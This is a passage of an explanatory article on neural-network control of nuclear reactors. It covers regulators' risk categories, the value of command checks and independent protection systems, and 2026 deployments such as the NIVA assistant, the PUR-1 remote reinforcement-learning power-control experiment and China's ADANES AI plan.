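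A good neural network controller could reduce the risk by causing fewer demands than the controller it replaces. Halving the demands would halve the risk. A check on the network's commands also helps. If a network would cause two extra demands a year, but the check and safe controller prevent 95% of them, only 0.1 extra demands a year remain, and the risk rises by 10% instead of tripling. This seems a strong reason to have both a check on commands and a protection system behind it.

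### The regulators' position

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how independently the AI acts.

| Effect of a failure | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, with a person supervising or not involved |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Region one: most freedom to use AI | Region two: less time for people to correct a fault |
| Potentially serious | Region three: for example, helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: for example, AI-optimised control or protection |

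In region three, people have time to check the AI's output before using it, although a mistake they miss could still be serious. In region four they may not have time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems, such as a verified backstop, have to handle its failures.

The regulators generally advise using the simplest suitable technology, because people can analyse more of the ways it might fail. They suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI system's outputs, so that trust depends on the whole design rather than on the AI. They write that where an AI system's failure would have grave enough consequences, it would be "very challenging to justify its use", though they expect methods of verifying AI might improve.

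They also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is slightly overstated, because counting failure-free tests can give an estimate for a fixed network, as it can for other software, although representative tests are hard to design. Their paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

The NRC began a separate review in June 2023 to see whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework generally sufficient, though clarification or new guidance might help in some areas. The NRC can therefore judge a proposal to use a neural network under its present rules, but a network in a protection system might not satisfy them.

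The position has changed little in 2026. The NRC's page on the subject, updated in December, describes fairly ordinary work, although it calls the technology "super intelligence". The agency is working with French and German organisations on software that classifies written reports of plant events, and experts still make the judgements. The NRC's November draft on digital upgrades could matter more for protection systems. According to Headwaters Wire, it is meant to help plants upgrade systems with higher safety significance, but it concerns digital equipment in general.

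The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in September 2025. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to maintenance, and includes risk assessment and explainability. Its advice is expert opinion and is not presented as a consensus of member states. According to the foreword, the industry still has to address gaps in technology, business value, public acceptance and the readiness of regulators before AI can move from research into operational use.

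### What is in use or on trial

The AI that American nuclear plants are adopting mostly assists people. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, developed with the industry's main operating, research and trade organisations (World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026)). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year and that most have done so. An assistant like NIVA doesn't move control rods, but its mistakes could still affect safety if engineers use its answers to plan work on safety equipment.

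A learned model has also helped control a real reactor, though a very small one. Idaho National Laboratory's news release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) describes an experiment at PUR-1, Purdue University's low-power reactor in Indiana. Computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power through a cloud service in Virginia. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. Power stayed steady without anyone at the site moving a control rod by hand. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) covered what appears to be the same experiment.

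*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the equipment keeps such experiments separate from the reactor's own controls. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way data link, so no command can return through it. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foils. The rod causes small changes in the chain reaction that the reactor's normal detectors can measure.

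The auxiliary rod has only a small effect on the reactor, so even the network's worst command can do only limited harm, and the reactor's own safety systems can still shut it down. Neither protection depends on the network. But a network that has to make large changes in a power station's output would need stronger rods, and engineers would have to replace this physical limit with logic that checks the network's commands. Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how accurately the learned model controlled the power, or how it compared with the ordinary control loop.

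In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan at a conference in Shanghai, an AI design for ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, quotes a *China Daily* report that lists five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents, and continuous improvement. The plan covers everything from design to maintenance, and China is developing a platform for testing it. Continuous improvement would be particularly challenging if it means retraining the networks that control the reactor, because each new version could change how often the protection system has to act.

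No neural network performs a protection function in any of these deployments and trials. The American assistants support staff, the network in New Mexico controlled a simulation, and Purdue's reactor kept its own safety systems. Zaremba quotes a suggestion that AI could shut a reactor down in the earliest stages of an accident, but describes no system that does this.
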